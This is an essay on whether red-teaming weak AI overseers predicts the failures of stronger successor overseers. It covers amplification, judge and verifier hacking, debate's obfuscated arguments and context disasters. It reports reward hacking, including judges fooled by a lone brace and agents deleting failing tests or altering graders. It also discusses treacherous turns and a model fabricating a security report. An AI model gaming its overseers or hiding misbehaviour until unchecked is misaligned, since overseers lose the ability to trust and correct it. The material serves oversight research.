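# Does red-teaming weak early overseers predict the failures of stronger ones?

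## What an early overseer is, and how to score a prediction about its successor

Developers train an AI model by scoring its outputs. An overseer is whatever scores, checks or approves a model's outputs, and it can be a person, another model, or a person helped by models. Oversight works as long as the overseer can tell good work from bad. When an unaided person can no longer do this, they start to reward answers that merely look right, so researchers have proposed several ways of using AI to help people judge. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) calls these methods amplified, or scalable, oversight.

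Some of the proposals build the overseer in stages. A weak overseer trains a model, and that model becomes part of the next overseer, which trains a stronger model. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) calls this "nested scalable oversight". In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind describes a simpler version called "bootstrapping", in which developers align one generation of AI (make it act as they intend) and then use it to judge the next.

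The first overseer in such a chain is weak and already available, so people can red-team it, which means deliberately searching for inputs or outputs that make it fail. Its successor, the usually stronger overseer that replaces it, may be years away. Developers want to know whether the failures they find today help predict the successor's. That depends on how errors pass from one overseer to the next and on what counts as a correct prediction.

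### One turn of the cycle

The best-specified chain is iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. It is for tasks that no program can score and no single person can do or judge. One example is choosing between two designs for a public transit system, where outcome data takes ten years to arrive. A person, H, cannot judge a whole design at a glance, but can split the question into parts (cost, usefulness, risks) and hand them to copies of the current model, X.

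They write Amplify^H(X) for the team made up of H and the copies. One turn of the cycle goes like this:

1. H takes a question Q and writes a subquestion. A copy of X answers it. H reads the answer, writes another subquestion, and after a fixed number of rounds composes an answer A to Q. This step is amplification.
2. A second model, H′, learns from the transcripts to imitate H's choices: which subquestion to ask, and how to combine the answers. The person then need not sit through every question.
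3. H′ and the copies of X answer many more questions, which yields a stock of pairs (Q, A).
4. X trains on those pairs until it can give, in one step, roughly the answer that took the whole team to produce. This step is distillation.

The improved X then goes back to step 1 as the helper. H is still the same person, so the successor overseer is H with better help. At the start X answers at random, so the overseer is in effect H alone. X first learns to answer the easy questions that H can answer unaided. H then uses X's answers to work out slightly harder ones, which X learns in turn, and so on. In the implementation all four steps run at the same time, so there are no clean generations, and "the early overseer" is the overseer at whatever point in training someone chooses to examine.

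The scheme assumes that a team of copies with a human coordinator does better than one copy. Christiano and colleagues tested it on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a graph, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the human. X, the model being trained, learned almost as fast as it did from the true answers. They acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can break interesting real tasks into parts. Results with actual people are mixed. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that CriticGPT, an AI critic, outperformed individual humans, but a human and the critic together did no better than the critic alone. If this held generally, the second overseer would be no stronger than its own helper, and the scheme would stop producing stronger overseers.

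### How a wrong approval travels

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of a person who has to defend a network. They split the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. Further splitting leads to questions that a person can answer directly, such as whether a line in a log file is suspicious.

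Suppose the first overseer has a blind spot in this task (the blind spot is invented, but the task is not). One log line records an intruder's login but is worded like routine maintenance, and H approves the answer "not suspicious". The line and the answer go into the training data, and X learns that similar lines are harmless. In the next round, H asks the broader question of whether anyone is attacking the servers. Copies of X now read the log lines instead of H, and they report nothing. H combines their reports into the answer "no attack on the servers", which becomes training data for the X that will help with the whole network. The misjudged line has now led to a confident statement about the whole network, and H never sees that line again.

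How far the error spreads depends on how X learns. If X imitates the overseer's answers, it should copy the mistake about as often as the overseer made it. X can instead learn whatever earns the highest score from the overseer, and Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would take this form. In that case, a rare mistake can become common. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which is about language models as graders of self-improving agents, warns that over thousands of iterations the optimizer "will find the cases where it is wrong and build on them". A model that earns reward for clean security reports could drift towards writing them in whatever style H approves too easily. This is usually called reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

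Some errors get caught along the way. In the toy experiments, the hand-written H returned a question mark whenever the sub-answers were inconsistent or inconclusive, and a person could do the same. Asking three copies and taking the majority answer also reduces random slips. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, an overview with Christiano's comments on it, calls this reliability amplification, and separates random slips from inputs that make the system fail every time. Voting doesn't help with those inputs because copies of one model share the flaw, so all three make the same mistake on the maintenance-style log line. The overview's remedy for such inputs, security amplification, is to show each copy so little information at a time that it can't contain a harmful input. Red teams mostly look for inputs that trigger a failure reliably, and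 a chain is likely to preserve those failures.

Accuracy falls with depth even when nobody is attacking. In the toy experiments, the team was slightly less accurate on questions at one level than X was on questions one level shallower, because each deeper answer depends on several shallower ones all being right. If an answer depends on four sub-answers, each independently right 98 percent of the time, all four are right about 92 percent of the time.

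Later designs add inspections to the cycle. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes one in which the amplified overseer searches the model for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour whenever the training target changes. Training the model directly on the results of such searches is called relaxed adversarial training. An overseer built from copies of a model can still miss what that model misses.

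### Judges, reward models and verifiers

Most of the evidence on overseers under attack comes from simpler systems than Amplify^H(X), and the differences matter when one reads the results.

A judge is a language model that grades another model's answers. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model, the policy, on maths problems with a judge's verdict as its only reward. One of their flawed judges, R1-Distill-Verifier, accepted a lone opening brace as a correct answer on 63 percent of the test problems. That percentage is a false-positive rate, the share of a given kind of bad output that an overseer accepts. These judges see the reference answer, grade without splitting the problem up, and stay fixed while the policy trains, whereas an amplified overseer has no answer key and changes as its helpers improve. But a copy of X within an amplified overseer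 does a judge's job when it answers "is this step correct?", so findings about judges apply more directly to the parts of an amplified overseer than to the whole.

A reward model learns from people's preferences to give outputs numerical scores. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes learning a reward function from the user's feedback and then training an agent on it by reinforcement learning. A reward model doesn't generate subquestions, and it outputs only a number, with no reasoning to inspect. It could still be part of a real chain, because the version of amplification that trains X on scores would first distil the overseer's judgements into a reward function.

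A verifier decides whether a task was completed. The term covers some fine-tuned judges, such as R1-Distill-Verifier, but usually means a program that runs tests on an agent's work. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) call a verifier hackable if an agent can reach the target reward without satisfying the instruction. They had three frontier models try to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks without seeing the verifiers' code, and confirmed hacks in 409 of the task environments, or 22 percent. Many such failures involve files and permissions, such as an agent deleting the failing test or altering the program that grades its work. A program also doesn't improve just because its helpers do; somebody has to rewrite it. Of the stand-ins, such a program is the least like an amplified overseer, but it is the easiest to attack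 thousands of times and score unambiguously.

A few present-day systems have real successors. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) trained a judge of images and text on data that the judge had helped to select, then repeated the process. The share of generated data that was kept rose from 19 percent at the start to 43 percent by the fourth iteration, and benchmark scores rose by about 10 percent in the first iteration and 3 percent in each one after it. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) alternates between improving a checker of mathematical proofs and using it to improve the model that writes them. It also uses extra computation to label harder proofs, which then improve the checker. In both systems, the overseer's errors can re-enter its own training, as they can in iterated amplification, but neither system has a person who decides how to split the question.

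### What a red team can predict

A red team that breaks an early overseer might claim that the same attack will still work on the successor. This is the narrowest claim and the easiest to check, because the team can save the attack and run it again.

The prediction might instead be that the same failure class, a group of failures with a common cause, will recur. For example, "reassuring wording stands in for evidence" is a class, and one maintenance-style log line is an attack within it. An attack's class is a poor guide to whether it works. Lyu and colleagues sorted degenerate answers into 14 families and found that the false-positive rate of a family's most typical string could differ from the family's average by as much as 67 percentage points. A class can also persist after one of its attacks is blocked. Zeng and colleagues describe a task that an agent could pass by faking a package,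 a process or a program file. Blocking one of these leaves the other two and their common cause, which is that the verifier checks for signs of the work instead of the work itself.

A prediction may also be about how often the successor fails overall, which requires no knowledge of any particular failure. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* makes estimates of this kind. It rates overseers and the systems they oversee on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead gives the stronger player an expected score of about 91 percent. In its numerical examples, nested oversight succeeds less than 52 percent of the time against systems 400 points above the first overseer.

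A prediction can correctly identify an attack that will work on a successor but be wrong about how often it will work. Lyu and colleagues tested both R1-Distill-Verifier and the base model it was fine-tuned from as judges. The fine-tuned model grades more accurately on a static test (0.979 against 0.933), but it accepts the lone brace on 63 percent of problems, compared with 13 percent for the base model, and the bare phrase "Thought process:" on 61 percent, compared with 37 percent. Someone who had found these two flaws in the base model would have been right to expect them in the fine-tuned one, but wrong to take its higher accuracy as a sign that they were fading.

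An overall rate also means little without knowing which outputs it covers. Before any seeding or judge training, Lyu and colleagues' policy produced answers from the 14 families in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so a rate measured on ordinary answers would have made the judges look nearly immune to those families. Training changes the mix of outputs. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), writing about AI systems that do alignment research, expects optimisation pressure to concentrate mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

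### Carry-over rate and coverage

The claims about attacks and classes can be checked with two ratios. The carry-over rate is the share of attacks found on the earlier system that still work on the successor. Coverage is the share of the successor's failures that belong to classes already found on the earlier system. The ratios have different denominators, so one can be high while the other is low.

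In an invented example that continues with the network, a red team finds 40 attacks on the early overseer and sorts them into five classes. Later, a second team tests the successor, reruns the old attacks and finds 30 failures in all.

| Failure class (all figures invented) | Attacks found on the early overseer | Of these, still working on the successor | Failures found in the successor |
|---|---|---|---|
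| Reassuring wording accepted as evidence | 14 | 1 | 9 |
| Warning signs scattered over several sub-answers | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| Unsupported claims to have checked something | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Unfamiliar file formats | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Contradictory sub-answers smoothed over | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| None of the five | – | – | 6 |
| Total | 40 | 6 | 30 |

Six of the 40 attacks still work on the successor, a carry-over rate of 15 percent. Of the successor's 30 failures, 24 fall in the five known classes, a coverage of 80 percent. Judged by coverage, the early red-teaming predicted the successor's failures well, though a developer who looked only at carry-over would call it nearly worthless. The old log line no longer works, for example, but eight new pieces of reassuring wording do, along with one old one.

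Carry-over can also be high while coverage is low. If 36 of the 40 attacks still worked on the successor, carry-over would be 90 percent. But if the successor had 300 failures and only 45 of them were in the old classes, coverage would be 15 percent.

Coverage is the more informative ratio, but it is also much easier to inflate, because a class as broad as "the overseer approved something bad" covers every possible failure. The early team should therefore fix its classes before anyone attacks the successor, and the people who sort the new failures should not know how well the prediction is doing. The second team should also search without the first team's list, because people look where others have already found something, and that alone raises coverage. Neither ratio accounts for severity, so the six failures outside the table's five classes might be the most serious. The samples are also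 small. Even if the 30 failures were independent draws, an observed coverage of 80 percent would be compatible with a true coverage of about 63 to 90 percent.

### Repaired, or merely out of date

Developers fix what red teams find, so carry-over drops whether or not the findings had any bearing on the successor. A carry-over of 15 percent could mean that testing worked and repairs closed 34 vulnerabilities that would otherwise have persisted. It could also mean that those 34 attacks relied on quirks of the early system that were going to vanish anyway. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) puts the transfer of attacks between generations of Google's Gemma chat models at 1.4 to 7.9 percent, and either explanation could account for this low rate.

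Low carry-over also does not mean that the new system is strong. Zeng and colleagues moved the grading of 102 terminal tasks into a separate sandbox, which receives only listed output files from the agent, and then had stronger models attack the result. When Claude Opus 5 worked from publicly documented exploits, its attack success rate (the share of attempts that succeeded) fell from 95.4 to 18.3 percent. When it could read the verifier's code, the rate fell only from 99.3 to 96.1 percent. GPT-5.6-Sol's rate fell from 88.2 to 3.9 percent with the documented exploits but rose from 82.4 to 89.9 percent with the code. After the change, the documented exploits seem to have hindered Opus 5, which succeeded more often without them (30.1 percent). These figures only approximate a carry-over rate, because the attackers used the exploits as guidance and did not replay fixed attacks, and because the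 "successor" is the same verifier in a safer setup. Still, a developer who tested only with the documented exploits would have greatly overestimated the security of the new setup.

Repair also distorts coverage. If the developers in the invented example had completely removed all five classes, the successor would have only the six failures outside them. Coverage would be zero, so the red team would get the lowest possible score when its work had been most useful.

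To tell whether early attacks fail on the successor because of the repairs or would have stopped working anyway, the developers need a successor without the repairs. They split the chain after the early red-teaming and before distillation, because X learns from whatever the overseer approves. Only one branch gets the repairs, and everything else about the training stays the same. Then they run the 40 attacks on both successors. If 26 work on the unrepaired successor and 6 on the repaired one, the red team had found lasting weaknesses and the repairs removed most of them. If about 6 work on each, the attacks would have stopped working without the repairs. The developers should also measure coverage on the unrepaired branch, with the same search effort on both branches.

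Lyu and colleagues ran a small test of how repairing an overseer changes what a policy exploits. They repeated four training runs with a rule that rejected one exploitable pattern, to simulate a patch, and kept the judge and the starting policy the same. Apart from chance variation between runs, any change in what the policy went on to exploit is therefore an effect of the patch. The test doesn't cover what happens when the judge also becomes stronger, as a successor would be.

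Training a second, deliberately unrepaired successor at full scale would be expensive, and few developers would want such a model. A cheaper design withholds some of the red team's findings from the people doing the repairs. If they never see two of the five classes, chosen at random, testing the successor on attacks from those two shows which failures persist without a deliberate fix. If they also never see a few attacks from the other three, testing on those attacks shows whether a repair fixed the cause or only the examples they were given.

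## The case for testing weak overseers first

Whether an unrepaired weakness survives into the successor depends partly on which of two sources, distinguished by Christiano in 2016, it came from. Some vulnerabilities come from the original overseer, a person who can fall for trickery, threats or a badly designed interface. Others come from the learning process, because a model that imitates the overseer can acquire flaws of its own or be unable to represent a secure way of behaving. A red team can look for the person's vulnerabilities today, before any training starts, but the model's arise only during training, and each round of distillation can add new ones.

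Four arguments support attacking weak overseers first. First, later overseers inherit the errors of earlier ones. Second, attacking weak systems is safe and takes few resources. Third, the testers can be stronger than the system they test. Fourth, some faults lie in the procedure for combining judgements, so they don't depend on how capable the judges are.

### Removing the original overseer's weaknesses

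Christiano's remedy for the person's vulnerabilities is security amplification, which he has also called robustness amplification and which is meant to make harmful inputs harder to find. A model that learns from a person inherits the person's weaknesses. Many copies of that model, combined in the right way, should be harder to attack than one copy. The next model learns from the combination, so it should inherit fewer weaknesses. Repeating the cycle would make attacks harder each time, even if the models never became more capable.

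Christiano proposed combining copies through meta-execution, in which each copy sees only a small piece of the input and refers to the rest by labels. In one of his examples, a model fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution each word goes to a different copy, so an attacker would have to steer the copies into producing the phrase themselves, and the copies can vary their wording at random to make this difficult. Christiano insists that the defense work without anyone knowing the phrase, because the attackers may be smarter than the people defending the system.

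His *Universality and security amplification* makes the argument more exact. Let µ(Q) be the probability that a person who picks questions by some random, well-meaning method picks Q. The complexity of Q is k(Q) = −log µ(Q), so a complex question is one that is unlikely to be picked. One way to pick a question is to take a random larger question and choose one of its parts. "When did [a] happen?" is part of many larger questions, so it is more probable, and therefore simpler, than most of them. If every question has 16 parts, a part is simpler than its parent as long as it leaves out about 5 bits of information, meaning that nobody could guess the parent from the part with a probability above 1 in 32.

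Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, and k_0 the complexity of the questions that are too simple to split. If k_A is greater than k_0, the team can break every question of complexity k_A into safe pieces, so the simplest attack on the team is more complex than the simplest attack on one person. Christiano doesn't think this definition of complexity is right and expects a better one to replace it.

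Red teams are needed to check that the simple questions are safe. A person who writes one question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, and ten people produce two million. Christiano guesses that people looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling does. If so, a year's work by ten people is worth between 20 million and 2 billion random questions. He would feel fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions contain no attack on a careful overseer, but unsafe assuming the same of 10^30.

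If this works, testing the weak overseer also tests the parts of its successors, because every later overseer is a larger arrangement of copies answering the same simple questions. The drawback is that the overseer can respond only to the billion or so most common queries. For example, it would have to translate a French sentence without any copy reading the whole sentence, and after enough rounds it might only be able to suggest using a dictionary.

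### When a stronger version inspects a weaker one

Security amplification does not address flaws that come from the learning process. Developers have to search the learned model itself for those. In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary looks for inputs that make the model behave unacceptably, and training penalises that behaviour. "Unacceptable" has a narrow meaning here that includes deceiving the overseer but excludes honest mistakes and failing to do anything interesting.

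Some of the relevant inputs are impossible to produce during training. Christiano's example is a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody has publicly factored. The model could check the factors in an instant if they ever appeared, but the adversary cannot supply them. Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* builds on Christiano's way round this, which is to let the adversary describe an input without constructing it. For a model M, the procedure runs as follows:

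1. The adversary proposes a description, called a pseudo-input, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048".
2. The amplified overseer, which consists of a person and copies of M, estimates how likely it is that an input fitting the description will turn up in deployment.
3. It also estimates how likely M, working alone, would be to behave unacceptably if such an input did turn up.
4. The two probabilities multiplied together give a penalty, and training adjusts M to lower it.

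If a description had a 1 percent chance of coming true and a 20 percent chance of setting off bad behaviour, multiplying the two would give a penalty of 0.002. Without the multiplication, an adversary could propose absurd descriptions, such as inputs chosen precisely so that M wants to kill everyone. Christiano's version had to restrict what the adversary could propose to rule these out. Hubinger's version mostly deals with them by giving them a small penalty, because M is unlikely to meet such inputs.

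The overseer's job is hard because copies of M help inspect M, so a misaligned M could corrupt its own inspection. Hubinger suggests keeping people involved and having an older, trusted version of M do the inspecting. If that version finds a fault, the developers search M's saved versions for the point where the fault appeared and retrain from just before it.

Even an honest overseer must be well calibrated, so that when it judges the risk to be low, the risk is low, including on inputs it cannot generate. If the model M is dangerous, the adversary must be able to find a description that would alert the overseer. There must also be an acceptable model that the overseer can confirm is acceptable, which Hubinger regards as the most critical condition. These conditions all depend on transparency, the ability to look inside a model and see what drives its outputs. The overseer has to know more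 about M than M does, and Hubinger thinks the approach is unlikely to work without transparency tools.

Relaxed adversarial training gives each model a tester stronger than itself, which is a good reason to start inspecting early. But each inspection covers only the current model. The next round of distillation produces a different model with its own flaws, so the developers have to inspect again.

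### What the successor inherits

The research non-profit FAR.AI argues in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that a system may learn to exploit its overseer's weaknesses as well as imitate them. Most plans for aligning a main AI system use helper systems to train or check it. If the helpers are open to attack, the main system may learn to exploit them, and then the plan fails. FAR.AI rates the danger, by its own subjective judgement, on whether the main system can exploit the helper and whether it gains anything by doing so.

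| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Amplification trained by imitation | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools used only for testing | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

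When the helper's verdict is the training signal, the model being trained has a strong incentive to hack the reward by exploiting the helper's mistakes. Amplification by imitation avoids this, and the helper also has reason not to ask its copies questions that are likely to make them fail. But the helper may know its own weaknesses well, and one corrupted answer could "infect" the rest of the tree of questions.

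FAR.AI's evidence that stronger systems stay exploitable comes from the board game Go. Its researchers trained an adversary with less than 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo, a superhuman Go program, and the adversary won 97 percent of its games against KataGo. The exploit also worked on two other programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. Go programs search through possible moves before they play, which turns more computation into better answers, roughly as adding copies does for an amplified overseer. More search made KataGo harder to exploit, but the researchers could still exploit it when it searched 10 million positions per move, far more than it needs to play at a superhuman level.

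This is fairly good evidence that amplification alone doesn't remove a weakness in the system it amplifies. It is weaker evidence about successors, because distillation would retrain the network, and nobody did that between the two levels of search. Unlike overseers, Go programs also don't judge anyone else's work.

### Simulated flaws in a word game

An experiment with the party game Codenames is more relevant to the question, because the researchers gave weak overseers known flaws and then checked which flaws remained when the overseers got help. They used sandwiching, in which a flawed overseer trains a model on a task that a better "reference" overseer can score accurately.

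In their simplified game, the policy, a version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, sees six good words and four bad ones and gives a one-word clue. A fixed guesser program picks words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops when it hits a bad one. The true score is the number of good words it has picked by then. The overseer is a short program that may ask the guesser which of two words is closer to the clue. The researchers simulated three flaws:

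- A lazy overseer doesn't check all the good words.
- A negligent overseer overlooks some of the bad words, two of the four in the standard version.
- A biased overseer gets the comparisons themselves wrong.

In the basic setup, the overseer had to score each clue unaided. Under "consultancy", the policy also listed the words it was aiming at, and the overseer only had to decide whether the guesser would pick all of them. This made up for laziness, since the overseer no longer had to go through the good words. Under "critiques", a second model, trained alongside the first, pointed to a bad word that the guesser would supposedly pick too early, and the overseer checked whether any such claim was right. This made up for negligence. Neither technique addressed bias.

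To find out how easily the policy could exploit any remaining flaws, the researchers added a bonus for exploiting them. The reward was R = R_o + α(R_o − R_r), where R_o is the flawed overseer's score, R_r is the score a flawless overseer would have given, and α sets the weight of the bonus. With a flaw that the technique didn't cover and no bonus, the true score tended to level off while the overseer's score kept rising. With the bonus, the true score rose at first and then fell.

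Under the basic arrangement, with an overseer that overlooked just one bad word, an α of 0.375 lowered the true score by about 0.65 but the overseer's score by only about 0.05, so someone watching the overseer's score would have noticed almost nothing. Under consultancy, the researchers needed the more negligent overseer and an α of 0.75 to lower the true score by about 0.3.

Consultancy and critiques took more computation than the basic arrangement but saved the overseer work. With flawless overseers, the basic arrangement reached a true score of 2.7 in about 50 training steps, consultancy in about 200 and critiques in about 300. Comparisons per clue fell from 8.96 in the basic arrangement to 4.52 with consultancy and 2.25 with critiques.

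Someone who had listed the unaided overseer's three flaws could have predicted what its assisted versions would get wrong, but only if they also knew which part of the overseer's job the help takes over. They would have expected negligence to persist under consultancy and vanish under critiques, and bias to persist under both. The researchers recommend that any claim that a sandwiching result will generalise should explain which part of the job the help takes over.

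Results from a real chain would probably be less tidy. The researchers wrote the flaws themselves, and they acknowledge that the code determines whether a technique covers a flaw. The overseer also gained help but no new abilities, so the experiment had little room for new kinds of failure.

### Cheap tests and strong attackers

Each run in the Codenames experiments used a small model and a scripted overseer, which made it possible to compare many combinations of flaw, technique and incentive. Attacks on such a system are also harmless, because a policy that fools the overseer only produces a bad clue in a word game. A red team working on a deployed overseer would not have the same freedom and would usually lack a flawless reference to score against.

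Tests that take few resources can be run in large numbers, but even a long record without failures doesn't establish that a system is secure. Hubinger calculates the chance of later failure when misbehaviour occurs at random. Suppose a system behaves acceptably in n tests, and before the tests every possible failure rate seemed equally likely. The chance of at least one failure in the next m uses is then m/(n + m + 1). If all of Christiano's 100 million questions pass without a failure, this chance is about 1 percent for a successor that asks a million questions, 50 percent for one that asks 100 million, and 99 percent for one that asks 10 billion. The assumption about failure rates is deliberately pessimistic, but the formula also assumes, optimistically, that later questions resemble the tested ones. That assumption fails when an attacker chooses the questions, because the attacker will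 pick ones unlike those tested.

Christiano and Wei Dai, a long-standing critic of his proposals, discussed how strong an attacker to defend against. Christiano wanted security only against attackers no smarter than the best AI that the available computing power could produce, since a much smarter attacker can always find a way in. Ordinary security holes are worse, because an attacker doesn't have to be much smarter than the defender to exploit them.

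Dai didn't see how this limit made the problem easier. He knew of two ways to secure a computer system: prove it secure, or find the holes before the attacker does. The second works only if the defenders can find everything the attacker could. Christiano thought adversarial training, perhaps with red teams, was the only realistic option. Dai objected that a red team finds the classes of vulnerability that suit its abilities, so an AI with other abilities may find other classes. A red team also learns from human judges what counts as a catastrophic failure, and the judges won't recognise every failure.

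Christiano answered that he hoped to use security amplification to shrink the set of bad inputs at each round, provided most inputs were safe to begin with.

Dai's objection still limits the value of the testers' head start. People and current frontier models can easily outclass a small early overseer, which helps them find its flaws. Its successor, however, will face the policy it is training, which may by then be as capable as any available tester. The choice of attacker matters a great deal: Zeng and colleagues' sandboxed verifiers withstood documented exploits far better than they withstood attackers who could read their code. Even a strong tester cannot provoke behaviour that a model will show only once it has more options, a problem known as a context disaster.

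### Faults in the procedure

A fault in the rules for combining judgements could show up whoever takes part, even if everyone is human. The best example comes from debate, a scheme in which two debaters defend opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Barnes and Christiano tested it with humans in both roles in *Debate update* (2020).

Researchers studying debate found several tricks that a dishonest debater could use and changed the rules to stop them. One trick was to use an ambiguous word and settle on its meaning only after hearing the other side. Cross-examination addressed this by letting the opponent make the debater commit to a meaning. Another trick was to frame the discussion with misleading claims, so the new rules let debaters argue about which answer was better in light of everything said in the round.

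Barnes and Christiano had no fix for one problem with debate, called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument for a false answer in which some step contains a fatal error, but nobody can tell which step it is. For example, if one step out of 200 were false, an honest opponent who picked a step to challenge would have a 1 in 200 chance of picking the right one. The opponent can tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest opponent could say the same about a long argument that was sound. If the judge accepts the complaint, sound arguments will lose too, but if the judge rejects it, the false answer wins. Barnes and Christiano thought the problem might also be an important limit on iterated amplification, which also relies on splitting a hard question into steps that someone can check.

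No AI system took part in these debates, yet they exposed a class of failure that theorists later found in their models of AI debate. In those models, a dishonest debater can use a strategy that takes little computation to force the honest one to solve a much harder problem. This is the strongest support for early testing, but it has a limit, which Barnes and Christiano themselves point to when they call the problem quantitative. The human debates show that obfuscated arguments exist, but not how large a question has to be before they make the verdict unreliable, or how often a trained model would produce them.

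Iterated amplification has procedural faults of its own. Christiano acknowledges that a group can go wrong even if every member behaves well. Suppose one copy answers the question "What does the user want?" and another is asked what behaviour would best satisfy that answer. Each step looks harmless, but the group ends up pursuing one copy's description of the user's wishes without anyone checking with the user. He thinks the person coordinating the group would need to be more than sensible and would have to understand which kinds of optimisation cause trouble.

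A critic took this further in a contest Christiano ran for objections to his approach. Meta-execution limits what each copy sees, but the copies pass messages, store results and act on them, and a system that does this can easily become able to run any program. An attacker could then make the group carry out the attacker's instructions without corrupting any single copy. In return-oriented programming, a similar attack on conventional software, the attacker strings together fragments of a program's own legitimate code to make it do something new. Splitting the input into small pieces may even help the attacker, because a copy that sees only a fragment is less likely to notice that the whole is malicious.

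Christiano's side could accept that such inputs exist and try to make them extremely hard to find, which is already the measure of success in security amplification. Christiano also hoped that the same techniques could protect groups as well as individuals. But he later added a note to his original proposal saying that meta-execution cannot work on its own, although he still found the basic approach plausible.

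Given this objection, a red team should test the copies as a group. A search through 100 million simple questions tests them one at a time, so it would miss an attack that exists only in the messages between them. Red teams don't have to wait for stronger models to test the group, because people can play the copies and follow the same rules.

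## The argument that greater capability brings new kinds of failure

Hubinger's formula for the chance of a later failure assumes that later questions resemble the tested ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that an AI's growth from weak to strong breaks this assumption, and that people can foresee several of the ways it will. *Context disaster*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which he wrote much of the AI alignment material, explains the problem with two barrels. Someone who draws 3,000 balls at random from Barrel A and finds no red ones can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its balls are red. They have learned nothing about Barrel B unless they have some reason to think the barrels are alike. A context disaster happens when an AI behaves well while it is weak (Barrel A) and then does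 harm once it is more capable or less confined (Barrel B).

Yudkowsky generally accepts induction. Electrons before and after January 2017 are technically two separate populations, but nobody expects their mass to have changed. Anyone who doubts that findings about weak AI extend to strong AI therefore also needs a reason, and Yudkowsky offers three kinds. His reasons concern outward behaviour, and not all of them apply to evidence from inside a model.

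In a context disaster, an AI makes decisions in the same way as before, but its circumstances have changed. Early testing can also fail for other reasons. Developers may be careless, or may lower their standards after every candidate fails, and an AI that modifies itself may turn into something else. In a chain of overseers, both the circumstances and the AI change, because amplification gives the same model more help and distillation produces a new model.

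### Three classes of foreseeable problem

Arbital calls one class of these failures "more options, more problems" and illustrates it with a simple fable about an AI built to make people smile. While the AI is weak, it can only do this by performing its tasks well. Once it controls some robots, it discovers that tickling people makes them smile, and the programmers alter it to stop the tickling. Later it learns enough about people to realise that heroin would make them "happy" by its definition. The AI's goal has the same flaw throughout, but the best way to achieve it becomes worse for people as the AI gains options. Patching can hide such a flaw by blocking only one expression of it, which is the idea behind the "nearest unblocked strategy".

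Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the term "treacherous turn" for the case where an AI notices that its aims differ from its programmers' aims, behaves as they would like until they can no longer stop it, and then pursues its own aims. In the fable, the AI holds back from giving anyone heroin because it remembers that the programmers repaired it after the tickling, which showed it which behaviour to hide.

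"Revving into the red" covers everything else that goes wrong when a system does more computation or is optimised more strongly. One of Arbital's examples is an AI that weighs possible explanations of the universe by their simplicity. It acts sensibly while it considers ordinary explanations, but with more computing power it starts to consider universes so vast that a minute chance of affecting them outweighs everything else. A hypothetical example closer to oversight is an overseer that rejects any report to which it can find a serious objection. That rule might work well when the overseer has time to consider five possible objections to each report, but lead it to reject every report when it can consider five thousand.

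Only the treacherous turn requires a strategic agent that can model its testers, has goals that extend beyond the test, and can wait. "More options, more problems" requires only a flawed goal and a wider range of options, so it can affect a system that is unaware of being tested. Revving into the red can result from added computation alone.

Arbital describes the first two classes in a common notation. Let V be the value of an outcome to us, with zero for not running the AI at all, and let U be the AI's utility function, which ranks outcomes by what the AI is pursuing. At time t the AI can understand and carry out a narrow set of plans, Π₁. At a later time u it has a wider set, Π₂. Let π₁ be the plan in Π₁ that the AI expects to yield the most U, and π₂ its favourite in Π₂. The two classes then look like this:

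| Expected value to us (V) | More options, more problems | Treacherous turn |
|---|---|---|
| Of π₁, as the programmers see it at time t | above 0 | above 0 |
| Of π₁, as the AI sees it at time t | above 0 | below 0 |
| Of π₂, as the AI sees it at time u | below 0 | below 0 |

They differ only in the middle row. In a treacherous turn, the AI already knows at time t that its plan will end badly for people. Arbital adds that the results may still be good up to time u and the harm may come later. In that case the programmers have not misread the tests, since the AI did behave well in them.

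### An overseer that ranks three options correctly

An overseer can make no mistakes when a model has few options, as an invented example shows. A model inspects a network that keeps 100 log files and writes a security report. The overseer gives one point for every log the report describes. At first the model can describe only logs it has read, and it has three ways of working. Later it learns to write a convincing description of a log it has never opened.

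| What the model does | Overseer's score | Real value of the report |
|---|---|---|
| Reads and describes 20 logs | 20 | 10 |
| Reads and describes 50 logs | 50 | 25 |
| Reads and describes 80 logs | 80 | 40 |
| Reads none and describes all 100 | 100 | −30 |

The made-up report has a negative value because the staff believe it and stop looking for intruders. When a tester compares the three early options in pairs, the overseer ranks all three pairs correctly. Adding the fourth option makes six pairs, and the overseer, applying the same rule as before, still ranks three of them correctly. But a model trained for the highest score will choose the made-up report, so the value of its work falls from 40 to −30.

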